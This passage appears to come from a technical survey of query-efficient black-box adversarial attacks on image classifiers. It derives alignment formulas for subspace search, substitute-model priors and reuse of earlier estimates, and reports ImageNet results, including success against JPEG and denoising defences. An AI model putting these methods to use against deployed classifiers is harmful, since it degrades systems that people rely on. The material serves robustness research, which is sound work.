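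An ImageNet model trained to resist transferred attacks gave a similar result. Its error rate rose from 27% to 41% after 20 queries and to 91% after 1,000, when the smallest blocks still contained more than 500 values. If the values are stored row by row, such a block covers over half a row of the picture, so the algorithm brightens or darkens whole stripes when it starts from all plus signs, as in the published pseudocode's example. The experiment had no random-stripe control, so part of the effect may come from the size of the perturbation alone. But the speed of these attacks suggests that neighbouring pixels often share a useful direction of change. If so, SignHunter benefits from a pattern in the gradient that its designers did not deliberately set out to use.

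## When does searching a smaller subspace help?

SignHunter's quick successes with blocks of neighbouring pixels suggest that image gradients have a pattern. An attacker can exploit such a pattern by confining every probe to a subspace, a set of directions with fewer dimensions than the image. The subspace takes fewer probes to search, but the attacker loses the part of the gradient outside it. The restriction helps when the subspace contains a larger share of the gradient's squared length than of the image's dimensions.

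### The break-even test

Let the subspace have m dimensions, and let A² be the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies inside it. (A is a number between 0 and 1 here, not the matrix of probes.) Probes inside the subspace measure nothing of the part outside. The attacker therefore faces the original problem with m dimensions instead of d, and q randomly oriented orthonormal probes capture an expected fraction q/m of the part inside. As a fraction of the whole gradient, this is

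E[γ²] = A²q/m

Searching all d dimensions gives an expected squared alignment of q/d. Restricting the search to the subspace multiplies this by A²d/m, so it helps when A² > m/d. For independent RGF directions, Cheng and colleagues derive A²q/(m + q − 1) from their covariance formula, which is nearly equal to A²q/m when q is far below m.

For example, a grid of 50 × 50 points in each of three colour channels has m = 7,500. On a 299 × 299 image, where d = 268,203, the break-even value of A² is about 0.028. If the subspace held half of the gradient's squared length, the squared alignment would be about 18 times as large as in the full space. With 50 probes, the alignment would rise from 0.014 to 0.058.

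A subspace chosen at random gives no such gain, because its A² averages exactly m/d. *Subspace Attack* (2019) tried random subspaces on 1,000 CIFAR10 images, with a fixed basis for each image and a limit of 2,000 queries. The experiment prompted a search for better bases.

An attacker can test a subspace before relying on it by measuring slopes along random unit directions. The average squared slope is ‖g*‖₂²/d in the full space and A²‖g*‖₂²/m in the subspace, so the restriction helps exactly when the average is larger in the subspace. Ten probes in each space would easily distinguish a ratio of 18 between the subspace and full-space averages from a ratio of 1, but would not easily distinguish 1.5 from 1. Cheng and colleagues estimate A from slopes like these.

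### The limit on alignment

An estimate built from probes in the subspace stays in the subspace, so its alignment with the gradient cannot exceed A. This limit rarely matters for a single estimate, because with A² = 0.5, an attacker searching the full space would need about 134,000 directions to reach it.

The limit matters more over a whole attack. In a region where the loss is linear, the earlier calculation for repeated steps gives the total movement a squared alignment of about A²Q/(m + Q). If the attack needs a total alignment of γ₁, the number of directions is

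Q ≈ mγ₁²/(A² − γ₁²)

When A is no larger than γ₁, no number of queries is enough. The table compares the full space with two hypothetical subspaces.

| Space searched | Directions for γ₁ = 0.1 | γ₁ = 0.2 | γ₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space, d = 268,203 | 2,700 | 11,200 | 17,900 |
| 50×50×3, with A² = 0.5 | 153 | 652 | 1,071 |
| 10×10×3, with A² = 0.05 | 75 | 1,200 | impossible |

The coarser grid has the higher ratio of A² to m, so it provides more squared alignment per probe. It is the best choice for a picture that is easy to attack, but is slower than the finer grid on a harder picture and fails on the hardest. The break-even test is slightly stricter for a whole attack, because A² must exceed m/d + γ₁²(1 − m/d). For the 50×50×3 grid with γ₁ = 0.1, this raises the threshold from 0.028 to 0.038.

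### Choosing the subspace

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) distinguishes attacks that use a fixed subspace from attacks that select one with a separately trained network. The simplest fixed subspace comes from tiling, in which the attacker divides the image into squares of k × k pixels and, within each colour channel, changes every value in a square by the same amount. This divides the number of dimensions by k².

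Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the gradient (3, 5, −1, 1) and the attacker tiles them in pairs. The tile averages give (4, 4, 0, 0), so A² = 32/36, or 0.89, which is above the break-even value of 0.5. If the gradient were (3, −3, 2, −2), every tile average would be zero and the attacker would measure nothing.

Ilyas and colleagues tested tiling on the gradients of 5,000 random ImageNet images. They replaced each gradient value with the average over its tile and calculated the cosine between the result and the original gradient. Averaging over tiles projects the gradient onto the tile subspace, so this cosine is A. They plotted it against tile length and described it as "relatively high", even for large tiles. The break-even cosine for tiles of length k is only 1/k. Their attack used six-pixel tiles, which turn a 299×299 image into a 50×50 grid, so it needs a cosine above 0.17 for tiling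 to help.

Tiling works only if neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values. Suya and colleagues describe an earlier attack that grouped pixels at random. If the gradient's components add up to about zero, random groups give an A² of about m/d on average, which is no better than searching the full space.

*QEBA* compared three other ways of choosing a subspace, each with 9,408 of the 150,528 dimensions of a 224×224 picture:

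- Interpolation: draw random values on a coarse grid and blend smoothly between them. Neighbouring patterns overlap, so they are not orthonormal, and A²q/m holds only approximately.
- Low frequencies: write the perturbation as a sum of cosine waves and keep the slowest quarter of them in each direction.
- Principal components: calculate gradients of substitute models on many pictures and keep the directions along which those gradients vary most.

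*QEBA* reports that A reached 0.5 in a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions. This is twice the break-even value of 0.25, so the restriction doubles the alignment. The paper gives a cosine of around 0.06 from 100 queries, but its formula allows at most 0.052. With the constant of about 0.8 that applies in high dimensions, the cosine is 0.041, compared with 0.021 without the restriction.

The experiments used HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's top label, on 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures. In each pair, the attacker tried to make one picture closely resemble the other while keeping its original label. Within 5,000 queries, the unrestricted attack reached a mean squared difference of 0.001 on 16% of pairs. Restricting the search to a subspace raised this to 40% with interpolation, 42% with low frequencies and 36% with principal components. These three results differ by at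 most three pairs, which is too few to rank the methods.

It is still surprising that principal components did not do clearly better, because, apart from the adjustment for the mean, they span the subspace that captures the most squared length, on average, from the gradients used to find them. *QEBA* suggests that 280,000 sample gradients were too few for so many dimensions. The attacked network's gradients may also have differed from the substitutes' gradients.

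AutoZOOM, an attack by Tu and colleagues, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The attacker trains the autoencoder in advance on natural pictures, keeps only the decoder, the half that reconstructs, and searches over its inputs. A decoder is generally nonlinear, so its outputs form a curved surface, and A²q/m is at best a local approximation. The decoder is also trained to reconstruct pictures, and a gradient may look quite different from a picture.

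### Results on ImageNet

Cheng and colleagues ran RGF with and without tiling on a 50×50×3 grid, using 50 directions per estimate. On Inception-v3 under ℓ2, tiling reduced the average number of queries from 1,309 to 910 and raised the success rate from 97.7% to 99.1%. Tiling also helped on the other networks and under ℓ∞.

| Network and norm | RGF: success, average queries | RGF with tiling: success, average queries |
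|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ℓ2 | 97.7%, 1,309 | 99.1%, 910 |
| VGG-16, ℓ2 | 99.8%, 749 | 100.0%, 372 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 99.6%, 673 | 99.7%, 429 |
| Inception-v3, ℓ∞ | 94.4%, 1,565 | 97.2%, 1,034 |
| VGG-16, ℓ∞ | 98.8%, 1,064 | 100.0%, 502 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 99.4%, 990 | 99.7%, 595 |

With each failure again counted as 10,000 queries, tiling reduced the number of queries by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.3.

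AutoZOOM did worse than unrestricted RGF. On Inception-v3, it averaged 2,443 queries and succeeded on 85.4% of pictures. Its decoder may not be the cause, because the attacks also differ in other ways. Suya and colleagues list AutoZOOM as using the Carlini–Wagner optimiser, which balances the size of the perturbation against misclassification, whereas RGF here uses PGD. Isolating the decoder's effect would require running the same optimiser with a decoder, with tiles and with no restriction.

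Tiling made a much larger difference against defended models. Under ℓ2, RGF's success rate rose from 41.5% to 70.4% against JPEG compression, from 19.5% to 54.9% against random resizing and padding, and from 50.3% to 83.7% against a network that removes noise. A likely reason is that compression and noise removal discard fine detail. Probes that change every pixel independently consist mostly of fine detail, so these defenses remove much of their effect before it reaches the classifier, while coarse patterns survive better.

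### Why the savings are smaller than the formula suggests

If A² were 0.5, tiling would multiply squared alignment by 18, yet it reduced the number of queries used in the attack on Inception-v3 by a factor of only 1.4. Cheng and colleagues do not report their estimates of A, so A² may have been below 0.5.

Much of the gap also comes from the step length. The PGD attack on Inception-v3 used a fixed step length, so in a linear region its progress per step was proportional to γ, not γ². Multiplying γ² by 18 then reduces the number of steps by a factor of only 4.2.

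*QEBA*'s results fit this explanation. Its restriction doubled the alignment, and the restricted attacks needed slightly more than half as many queries as HopSkipJump for similar success. On the same reasoning, the saving on Inception-v3 would imply an A² of only about 0.06. That figure is probably too low, because several other effects could have reduced the saving:

- A varies between pictures. If A² were 0.9 for half of the pictures and 0.1 for the rest, it would average 0.5, but the number of steps would fall by a factor of 2.8 instead of 4.2. The pictures with low A dominate the average.
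- Each step uses at least 51 queries, so a picture that falls after one step cannot get any cheaper. On VGG-16 under ℓ2, the attack with tiling averaged only about seven steps.
- The loss may curve more along coarse patterns than along random ones, which would reduce the gain from each step.
- Some successes may owe more to the large random part of the movement than to the part along the gradient. Better alignment would speed up those attacks less.

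Measuring A on each picture, along with the number of steps, would show how much each of these matters.

### Sparse gradients

To choose a useful subspace, the attacker has to know in advance which directions matter. The attacker can instead assume that the gradient is sparse, meaning that only k of its d components are far from zero, without knowing which ones. These components may correspond to individual pixels or to patterns in another known basis, such as wavelets, which are short wave patterns of different sizes and positions.

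Compressed sensing methods recover a sparse vector from far fewer than d readings. They need probes that mix all the components, as random directions do, and a recovery rule that favours sparse answers. The standard rule takes the vector with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those that fit the readings, whereas the projection estimator takes the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

Suppose the gradient is (0, 0, 12), and a probe along (1, 2, 3) returns 36. The projection points along (1, 2, 3) and has an alignment of 0.80 with the gradient. The ℓ1 rule returns (0, 0, 12), which is correct. But if the gradient is (12, 0, 0), the probe returns 12, and the ℓ1 rule returns (0, 0, 4), which has an alignment of 0, while the projection has an alignment of 0.27. One reading is too few to identify the important component reliably.

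With random Gaussian probes, exactly recovering a gradient with k nonzero components out of d takes about 2k ln(d/k) readings when k is much smaller than d. For a 299×299 picture, d is 268,203, so recovering a gradient with 1,000 nonzero components would take about 11,000 readings. With 100 readings, the attacker could recover only four or five nonzero components, so one small batch would not be enough to recover even a fairly sparse gradient.

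Ilyas and colleagues found no significant sparsity in image gradients in any of the three bases they tried: pixels, a standard family of wavelets, and principal components. They took the gradients of Inception-v3 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and calculated how much of each gradient's weight was in its largest k components. They acknowledge that gradients could still be sparse in some other basis.

This result is compatible with the success of tiling. In *QEBA*'s example, the subspace holds 25% of the gradient's squared length in 6% of the dimensions. That is enough to quadruple the squared alignment, because probes inside the subspace are unaffected by the other 75%. In compressed sensing, every probe's reading depends on the whole gradient, so components that the sparse model leaves out act like noise. If they carry most of the gradient's length, they can obscure the few components that the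 attacker is trying to find.

Later optimisation methods for sparse gradients build this kind of recovery into each step, so the number of readings per step grows roughly with k log d instead of d. These methods suit functions that depend mainly on a few inputs. The evidence from Inception-v3 suggests that an image classifier's loss is not such a function, at least in the three bases tested.

### Learning a subspace

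More recent attacks try to learn a good subspace from data. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first proves that adversarial perturbations are low-rank. A classifier with C labels has C scores, and the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the scores' gradients, so it lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions.

The proof is correct, but an attacker cannot use it to choose where to search. Any single gradient lies in a one-dimensional subspace, its own line. The C-dimensional subspace changes from input to input, and finding it requires the gradients the attacker lacks. Liu and colleagues also treated each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix and kept only the largest 20% of its singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns. The median ℓ2 size of the perturbations rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. However, those patterns came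 from each perturbation itself, so the test does not show that one subspace suits many pictures.

Their attack does depend on a shared subspace. They calculate a reference model's gradients on 9,000 ImageNet pictures and weight them by maps of which pixels influenced the model's decision. They train an autoencoder on the weighted and unweighted gradients, then use its decoder, which stays fixed during the attack, to turn short random vectors into probes. Unlike AutoZOOM's decoder, this one learns from gradients rather than pictures.

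Liu and colleagues combined the decoder with the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues. The median ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the model fell from 11.18 to about 2.7 in one set of runs and from 10.55 to about 4.0 in another. Four methods of making the maps gave nearly identical results.

These improvements are large, but it is hard to tell from them how many fewer queries a restricted attack needs. Liu and colleagues gave every attack enough queries to approach convergence. In the linear model, restricting an attack with unlimited queries can only hurt it, because the restriction excludes part of the gradient. A fourfold reduction therefore suggests that the unrestricted attack was still far from the best perturbation when it stopped. The comparison also does not show whether the decoder does better than simple tiles.

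*ZOBA* (2026) uses queries to choose the subspace as well as to search within it. It tests this on a universal perturbation, a single change meant to fool a classifier on many pictures, using MNIST pictures of the digit 4. The perturbation is Xz, where the columns of the matrix X span a 100-dimensional subspace and z is a list of 100 weights. An inner search looks for the z that most reduces the classifier's average confidence in the correct label, while an outer search adjusts X to make the perturbation smaller.

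X has 78,400 entries, a hundred times the number of pixels in the picture. For a single picture, learning X from queries would be harder than estimating the gradient directly. Learning X makes more sense for a universal perturbation, because the same queries serve every picture that the perturbation fools.

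## How much is a substitute model's gradient worth?

An attacker often has another classifier for the same task, such as a network whose weights are public. Backpropagation through this substitute model gives its exact gradient at the current picture without querying the target. Let v be that gradient scaled to length one, and let α be its alignment with g*, the target's true gradient. On a large picture, v can be worth hundreds of random probes even when it is nearly perpendicular to g*.

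### Converting alignment into probes

A step along v has a squared alignment of α², and q random probes provide q/d on average. The two are equal when

q = α²d

On a 299×299 colour picture, where d = 268,203, an α of 0.1 therefore matches about 2,700 random probes. An α of 0.02 matches 107, and an α of 0.0019, the typical alignment of a single random direction, matches one. The same α matches fewer probes on smaller pictures. An α of 0.1 matches 31 probes on CIFAR10 and 8 on MNIST.

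The usefulness of a nearly orthogonal substitute gradient therefore depends on the size of the picture. Suya and colleagues had expected substitute gradients to help guide a query attack. They measured cosines close to zero between substitute and target gradients on MNIST and CIFAR10, cited an earlier report of the same on ImageNet, and did not pursue the idea. That was reasonable on MNIST, where even a cosine of 0.05 is worth only two probes, but the same cosine is worth 670 probes on a 299×299 picture.

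The equivalence holds for one step, and it can exaggerate what v is worth over a whole attack. If both models' losses are linear, v never changes, so an attacker who keeps following it has an alignment of α after any number of steps. Fresh random probes have independent errors, which partly cancel. In that case v is worth about α²d probes once, not at every step. If the errors in v changed independently from step to step, it would be worth that many each time. Real substitutes presumably fall somewhere between these cases, which is a good reason to combine v with queries. (The count also leaves out the cost of getting a substitute. Suya and colleagues note that training one by querying the target takes many queries and has had limited success on complex models.)

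### Tilting the probes towards the substitute

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues combined the two sources of information in a method called prior-guided RGF, or P-RGF. At each step, the attacker does the following:

1. Calculate v from the substitute and estimate α.
2. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 from α, q and d.
3. If λ is 1, return v and make no random probes.
4. Otherwise, draw q directions of the form u = √λ v + √(1 − λ) r, where each r is a random unit vector perpendicular to v.
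5. Estimate the gradient from these directions as in ordinary RGF.

With λ = 1/d, the probes weight all directions equally on average. A larger λ tilts them all towards v, and λ = 0 makes them perpendicular to it.

The best λ comes from the covariance formula for an estimator's quality F. The tilted probes have the covariance matrix

C = λvvᵀ + ((1 − λ)/(d − 1))(I − vvᵀ)

Substituting this into the formula and maximising F gives three cases:

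- λ* = 0 if α² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2)
- λ* = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2)
- otherwise, λ* = (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1)

The best weight rises with α. If v is better than a random direction, the weight falls as q grows, because an attacker with more probes needs the substitute less.

With q = 50 on a 299×299 image, the rule returns v unchanged once α exceeds about 0.019. At that threshold, v alone is as good as 99 random probes, about twice the 50 the attacker planned to make. Below it, λ* drops quickly, to 0.025 at α = 0.015 and 0.013 at α = 0.01. A weight of 0.013 is still a strong tilt toward v, because it is about 3,500 times the neutral value of 1/d.

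### Estimating α

The attacker can estimate α by measuring both parts of a ratio:

α = ⟨v, g*⟩ / ‖g*‖₂

One finite difference along v gives the numerator. If it is negative, the attacker reverses v. Cheng and colleagues estimate the denominator, the gradient's length, by measuring slopes along ten extra random unit vectors, because the average squared slope is ‖g*‖₂²/d.

With ten slopes, this estimate is typically off by about 22%. That is accurate enough to distinguish an α of 0.005 from one of 0.02, but not to measure α precisely when it is near the threshold. Cheng and colleagues repeat the ten probes only every ten steps, since the gradient's length usually changes slowly.

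The same measurements give the value of v in random probes directly:

α²d ≈ (slope along v)² / (average squared slope along random directions)

If the slope along v is ten times the typical random slope, v is worth about 100 probes. On a 299×299 picture this means an α of 0.019, just enough for P-RGF to skip the random probes. Such a step takes about three queries on average: one for the loss at the current input, one for the slope along v, and one for the length probes, since ten of these are made every ten steps. A step that also uses 50 tilted probes takes about 53.

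### Measuring the substitute's direction once

Tilting has the drawback that each probe returns a single number, which combines the slope along v with the slope along a random direction. Suppose g* = (3, 4, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0), so α is 0.6, and the random direction is r = (0, 0, 1), along which the loss is flat. With λ = 0.5, the tilted probe is (0.71, 0, 0.71). The slope along it is 2.1, and the estimate points along the probe, so its alignment with g* is 0.42. Separate probes along v and r would return slopes of 3 and 0, so the estimate would give r no weight and keep v's alignment of 0.6.

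The projection estimator makes separate measurements of this kind. In their 2021 convergence analysis, Cheng and colleagues probe v once, then probe q random orthonormal directions perpendicular to it, and add up all q + 1 directions weighted by their slopes. The expected squared alignment is

E[γ²] = α² + (1 − α²)q/(d − 1)

The first term is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along v. The remaining share, 1 − α², lies in the other d − 1 dimensions, and the random probes capture a fraction q/(d − 1) of it on average.

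The table compares the methods for q = 50 on a 299×299 picture. It gives squared alignment multiplied by d, which is the number of random probes that would do equally well. (The tilted column uses F, which slightly understates expected squared alignment.)

| α | Substitute alone | 50 tilted probes, best λ | Projection: v and 50 random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 7 | 51 | 57 |
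| 0.01 | 27 | 57 | 77 |
| 0.015 | 60 | 71 | 110 |
| 0.05 | 670 | 670 (returns v) | 720 |

At α = 0.01, v is worth 27 probes. Tilting gains only 7 of them, while the projection gains all 27. The projection uses no more queries than P-RGF, which also measures the slope along v but uses it only to choose λ. The projection doesn't require estimating α or choosing a weight, because the measured slope is the right weight.

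A bad substitute does little harm to the projection. Even with α = 0, the expected squared alignment is q/(d − 1), slightly more than q random probes provide in the full space. The attacker loses only the extra query along v. Using that query on another random direction would give an expected squared alignment of (q + 1)/d, so querying v is better whenever α² exceeds 1/d.

P-RGF saves queries by skipping the random probes when v is good enough, and an attacker using the projection can add the same rule. At α = 0.05, 50 extra queries raise the squared alignment by only about 7%.

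### Results on ImageNet

Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF with ResNet-152 as the substitute, using the same pictures, limits and step sizes as their RGF experiments. They also tested gradient averaging, which adds v to a normalised RGF estimate, weighting each roughly in proportion to its alignment. Because v and the random estimate are nearly perpendicular, averaging gives almost the same alignment as the projection.

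| Method, ℓ2 | Inception-v3: success, average queries | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, λ = 0.5 | 96.5%, 1,119 | 97.8%, 710 | 98.7%, 635 |
| P-RGF, λ = 0.05 | 97.8%, 1,021 | 99.7%, 624 | 99.3%, 511 |
| P-RGF, adaptive λ | 98.1%, 745 | 99.6%, 331 | 99.6%, 265 |
| Gradient averaging, adaptive weight | 97.9%, 735 | 99.7%, 320 | 99.5%, 250 |
| P-RGF, adaptive λ, with tiling | 99.1%, 649 | 99.8%, 250 | 99.6%, 232 |

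On Inception-v3, the adaptive weight reduced the average number of queries from RGF's 1,309 to 745. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, RGF used 1.6 to 2.3 times as many queries as the adaptive method across the three networks. The saving was largest on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the substitute. Under ℓ∞, the average on Inception-v3 fell from 1,565 to 979, though the success rate also fell, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

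A fixed λ of 0.5 was much less effective. With failures counted the same way, it used more queries than RGF on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so the substitute made those attacks worse. This can happen because, according to the formula for F, 50 probes with λ = 0.5 at α = 0.005 provide only as much alignment as about nine random ones, since most of each probe points along a nearly useless v.

Gradient averaging did about as well as P-RGF, although in theory its estimates should be better when α is small. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of separate measurement, because the two methods skipped the random probes at different thresholds. Gradient averaging skipped them when v was worth at least 25 random probes, and P-RGF when v was worth at least 99.

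Tiling and the substitute partly replace each other. On Inception-v3, adding the substitute cut the average number of queries by 43% without tiling, but by only 29% with tiling, from 910 to 649. In an m-dimensional subspace that holds a share A² of the gradient's squared length, v is worth α²m/A² probes. If the 50×50×3 grid held half of the squared length, v with an α of 0.1 would be worth 150 probes, compared with 2,700 in the full space.

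On defended models, Cheng and colleagues used a smoothed version of the substitute's gradient. Against random resizing and padding, under ℓ2, the success rate rose from 19.5% with RGF to 60.4% with P-RGF and 72.8% with gradient averaging. Against the denoising network, P-RGF barely improved on RGF (51.4% vs. 50.3%), but gradient averaging reached 66.6%. The substitute's gradient is useful here partly because it doesn't depend on the target's disturbed loss values.

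### Why the substitute helps most at the start

Cheng and colleagues also tracked alignment during attacks on Inception-v3. The substitute's gradient was useful at first but became less so as the attack went on, and the average λ* fell with it. The combined estimate stayed better aligned than v. A weight that suits the first few steps is therefore too large later, which helps explain why every fixed λ did worse.

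If both losses were linear, α would stay constant, so at least one of the gradients must change direction as the image changes. A plausible explanation is that the early steps follow v and exhaust the progress available in directions where the two models agree. Further progress then depends on directions specific to the target, and the substitute contains little information about them.

Suya and colleagues use the substitutes only at the start. They run a complete PGD attack on several substitutes, try the result on the target, and, if it fails, start a query attack from it. In targeted attacks on an ordinary MNIST classifier, this reduced the queries AutoZOOM needed per success from 1,610 to 282. The target was fooled immediately by 62.8% of the altered pictures, but even without them the number fell from 3,248 to 770. On ImageNet, only 3.4% transferred immediately, and NES needed 23% fewer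 queries.

Many MNIST examples transferred even though the gradients were almost orthogonal. Suya and colleagues suggest that gradients are noisy and sensitive to small changes in the input. If so, the noise could partly cancel over the 100 steps of PGD, so that the total movement aligns with the target's gradient better than any single step does.

### Using several substitutes

The projection estimator can include any number of prior directions, at one query each. (A prior can also come from the previous gradient estimate.) The attacker first makes the k directions orthonormal, by subtracting from each one its overlap with those before it. If α₁, …, α_k are the alignments of the resulting directions, the expected squared alignment is

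Σαᵢ² + (1 − Σαᵢ²)q/(d − k)

A second substitute is most useful if its gradient differs from the first's. If two substitutes' gradients each have an alignment of α with the target's gradient and a cosine of c with each other, their combined squared alignment is 2α²/(1 + c). For α = 0.1 on a 299×299 picture, the first is worth about 2,700 random probes. The second raises this to about 5,400 if c = 0 and about 3,600 if c = 0.5, but adds nothing if the two gradients are identical.

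Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, adapted this projection to attacks that receive only the predicted label. They report that adding substitutes improved performance further, and argue that setting the prior's weight by hand limited earlier label-only methods.

One substitute can also supply many directions. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) draws its probes from the gradients of randomly weighted sums of a substitute's class scores. These gradients all lie in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are labels. The target's gradient lies in an unknown subspace of the same kind, and the substitute's subspace is a guess at it. With 1,000 labels and a 299×299 image, restricting the search to the guessed subspace helps if it contains more than 0.4% of the target gradient's squared length.

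In targeted attacks on ImageNet, this method reached much smaller perturbations than P-RGF. *Diversity can be Transferred* attributes this to more precise gradient estimates, though it infers that precision from how well the attacks worked. Suya and colleagues had left open whether substitute gradients can help with targeted attacks. Substitutes appear to be useful there, but the gradient of a single loss may not be the best way to use them.

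### Alignment with newer models

Training a model to resist adversarial examples changes which substitutes work best for it. *RobustBlack* (2024) measured the cosine between the cross-entropy gradients of many pairs of ImageNet models, averaged over 1,000 images. Robust targets' gradients aligned better with those of robust substitutes than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different.

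Attack success followed the same pattern. Ordinary substitutes did better than robust ones by an average of 35 percentage points against an ordinary ResNet-50, while robust substitutes did better by 6 points against robust targets. Attacks on robust targets still rarely succeeded. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, an attack that combines several substitutes fooled a robust Swin-L, a large transformer network, on 12.55% of pictures when it included robust substitutes and 1.26% when it didn't. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained could include one substitute of each kind in a projection and use the measured slopes to choose between them.

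The substitute's model family matters for vision-language models too. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a version of CLIP, which matches pictures with text, as the substitute. They optimised perturbations on ordinary pictures, on random noise and on the average of the dataset's pictures. The gradients of perturbations from noise and from the average picture aligned better with those of another version of CLIP than with those of ALBEF and TCL, two models that combine pictures and text differently. For ALBEF and TCL, perturbations from ordinary pictures aligned better. Yu and colleagues conclude that part of a substitute's gradient reflects the model rather than the picture.

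Their attack tries to remove that part by estimating a model-specific direction b from a nearly featureless picture and subtracting the component of v along b when the two point the same way. If v has a cosine of 0.6 with b, and b is perpendicular to the target's gradient, the subtraction raises α from 0.1 to 0.125, which makes v worth 56% more random probes. But if b has a cosine of 0.05 with the target's gradient, the subtraction also removes useful information, and α falls to 0.0875. Yu and colleagues allow no queries to the target, so their attacker cannot check which case applies. An attacker with queries could treat b as a second prior and measure the slope along it.

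A substitute's gradient can also vary widely between crops of the same picture. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) examined an attack that compares random crops of two pictures to fool large vision-language models. The substitute's gradients were nearly orthogonal between two crops of the same picture, and also between consecutive steps of the attack. A revised attack that uses several crops per step raised the similarity between consecutive steps' gradients to about 0.2.

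These are comparisons of a substitute with itself, so they do not measure α. They do suggest that averaging gradients over several crops could raise it without additional queries to the target. If ten crops gave mutually orthogonal gradients, each with the same positive alignment α with the target's gradient, their average would have an alignment of √10 α and be worth ten times as many random probes as one crop's gradient.

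## How can information from earlier steps be reused?

At a single input, an attacker with no prior knowledge gains nothing by choosing later probes based on earlier results. But an attack visits many inputs, each close to the last. If the gradient changes little between steps, the attacker can use the previous estimate as a prior for the new gradient's direction.

### How fast the gradient turns

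Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD with NES estimates on 1,000 random ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step. With the step size of their earlier NES attack, successive gradients typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They then tried longer steps, up to an ℓ2 length of 4, a typical limit for the whole perturbation, and report that successive gradients were still significantly correlated at that length.

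The cosine of 0.9 is between true gradients, which the attacker never sees. Two independent estimates, each made from 50 random directions on a 299×299 image, would have an expected cosine of about 0.0002 even if the gradient had not changed between steps.

An old estimate can become useless even when the gradient barely changes. Suppose the loss is a round dome, and the attacker takes the best possible step along a direction whose alignment with the gradient is 0.02. The step removes all the slope along that direction and leaves the rest of the gradient unchanged. The old and new gradients have a cosine of 0.9998, yet the old direction is now perpendicular to the new gradient. The old estimate's usefulness depends on how much slope remains along it, which the attacker can measure with one more probe.

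### Keeping the last estimate as a probe

In 2019, Meier and colleagues proposed probing along the previous gradient estimate when training neural networks from loss values alone. Their method is the projection estimator with a prior direction, but the prior is the previous estimate instead of a substitute model's gradient. At each new input, the attacker probes along the previous estimate and q new random directions.

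For example, let g* = (3, 4, 12), and suppose the attacker has probed the first two axes. The estimate is (3, 4, 0), with an alignment of 0.38. At the next input, the attacker probes along (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction of that estimate, and along the third axis. If the gradient has not changed, the slopes are 5 and 12, and the new estimate is (3, 4, 12), which is exact. If the gradient has turned slightly, to (4, 3, 12), the slopes are 4.8 and 12, and the alignment is 0.994.

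Momentum, a standard technique in neural network training, also reuses old directions, but gives them a fixed weight. Here the attacker measures the old direction again at every step, so a direction that is no longer useful gets a weight near zero.

If the gradient never changes, each step captures on average a fraction q/(d − 1) of the gradient's squared length that the estimate still misses. With 50 random directions per step on a 299×299 picture, the alignment grows from 0.014 after one step to 0.136 after 100. An attacker who stores only a single vector needs about 0.69d random directions in total to reach an expected squared alignment of one half, compared with 0.5d for an attacker who keeps every reading and never probes the same part of the space twice.

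### When the gradient turns at random

Real gradients do change, and Theorem 2 of Meier and colleagues treats a simple version of this. Let c be the cosine between successive gradients, and suppose that the new part of each gradient points in a uniformly random direction perpendicular to the old gradient. If the last estimate had a squared alignment of A, the expected value after the next step is

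(c²A + (1 − c²)(1 − A)/(d − 1))(1 − q/(d − 1)) + q/(d − 1)

The term c²A is what survives of the old estimate, and the last term is what the fresh probes add. The other pieces are tiny when q is far below d. Expected squared alignment therefore settles where the loss from turning balances the gain from probing, at about

(q/d) / (1 − c²)

With c = 0.9, the divisor is 0.19, so squared alignment settles at about 5.3 times what the fresh probes provide by themselves. (Meier and colleagues present their limit as one for the cosine, but the recursion gives it for the squared cosine. For 50 probes on a 299×299 picture, the limit is 0.00098, so the cosine settles near 0.031.)

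| Cosine c between successive gradients | Random probes that would do as well | Alignment | Steps to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 264 | 0.031 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 2,490 | 0.096 | 114 |

The table assumes 50 fresh probes per step at 299×299. When the gradient turns slowly, the estimate eventually becomes much better but takes longer to build. At c = 0.99, the attacker needs about 5,800 probes to get most of the benefit, which is more than half of a 10,000-query budget.

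The assumption that the gradient turns randomly is optimistic. In an attack, the gradient turns because the image has moved along the estimated direction, and where the loss is concave, this movement reduces the slope in that direction.

### What the extra alignment is worth

An attack with c = 0.9 usually needs more than the one-fifth of the queries that this value suggests. The picture already retains information from earlier steps, because its position is their sum. Even keeping every reading in an exactly linear region would raise the total squared alignment by only about 1% at Q = 2,700, as the earlier budget calculation showed.

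If an attacker takes 27 steps of fixed length in such a region, with 100 new probes each, reusing the last estimate at each step moves the picture about 3.6 times as far along the gradient as using only new probes. It also moves the picture about 4.3 times as far in total, because each step repeats errors from earlier steps that would otherwise mostly cancel. The total movement's squared alignment with the gradient is therefore about a third lower. An attacker who didn't reuse estimates could move the picture farther along the gradient, for the same total distance, by making every step 4.3 times as long.

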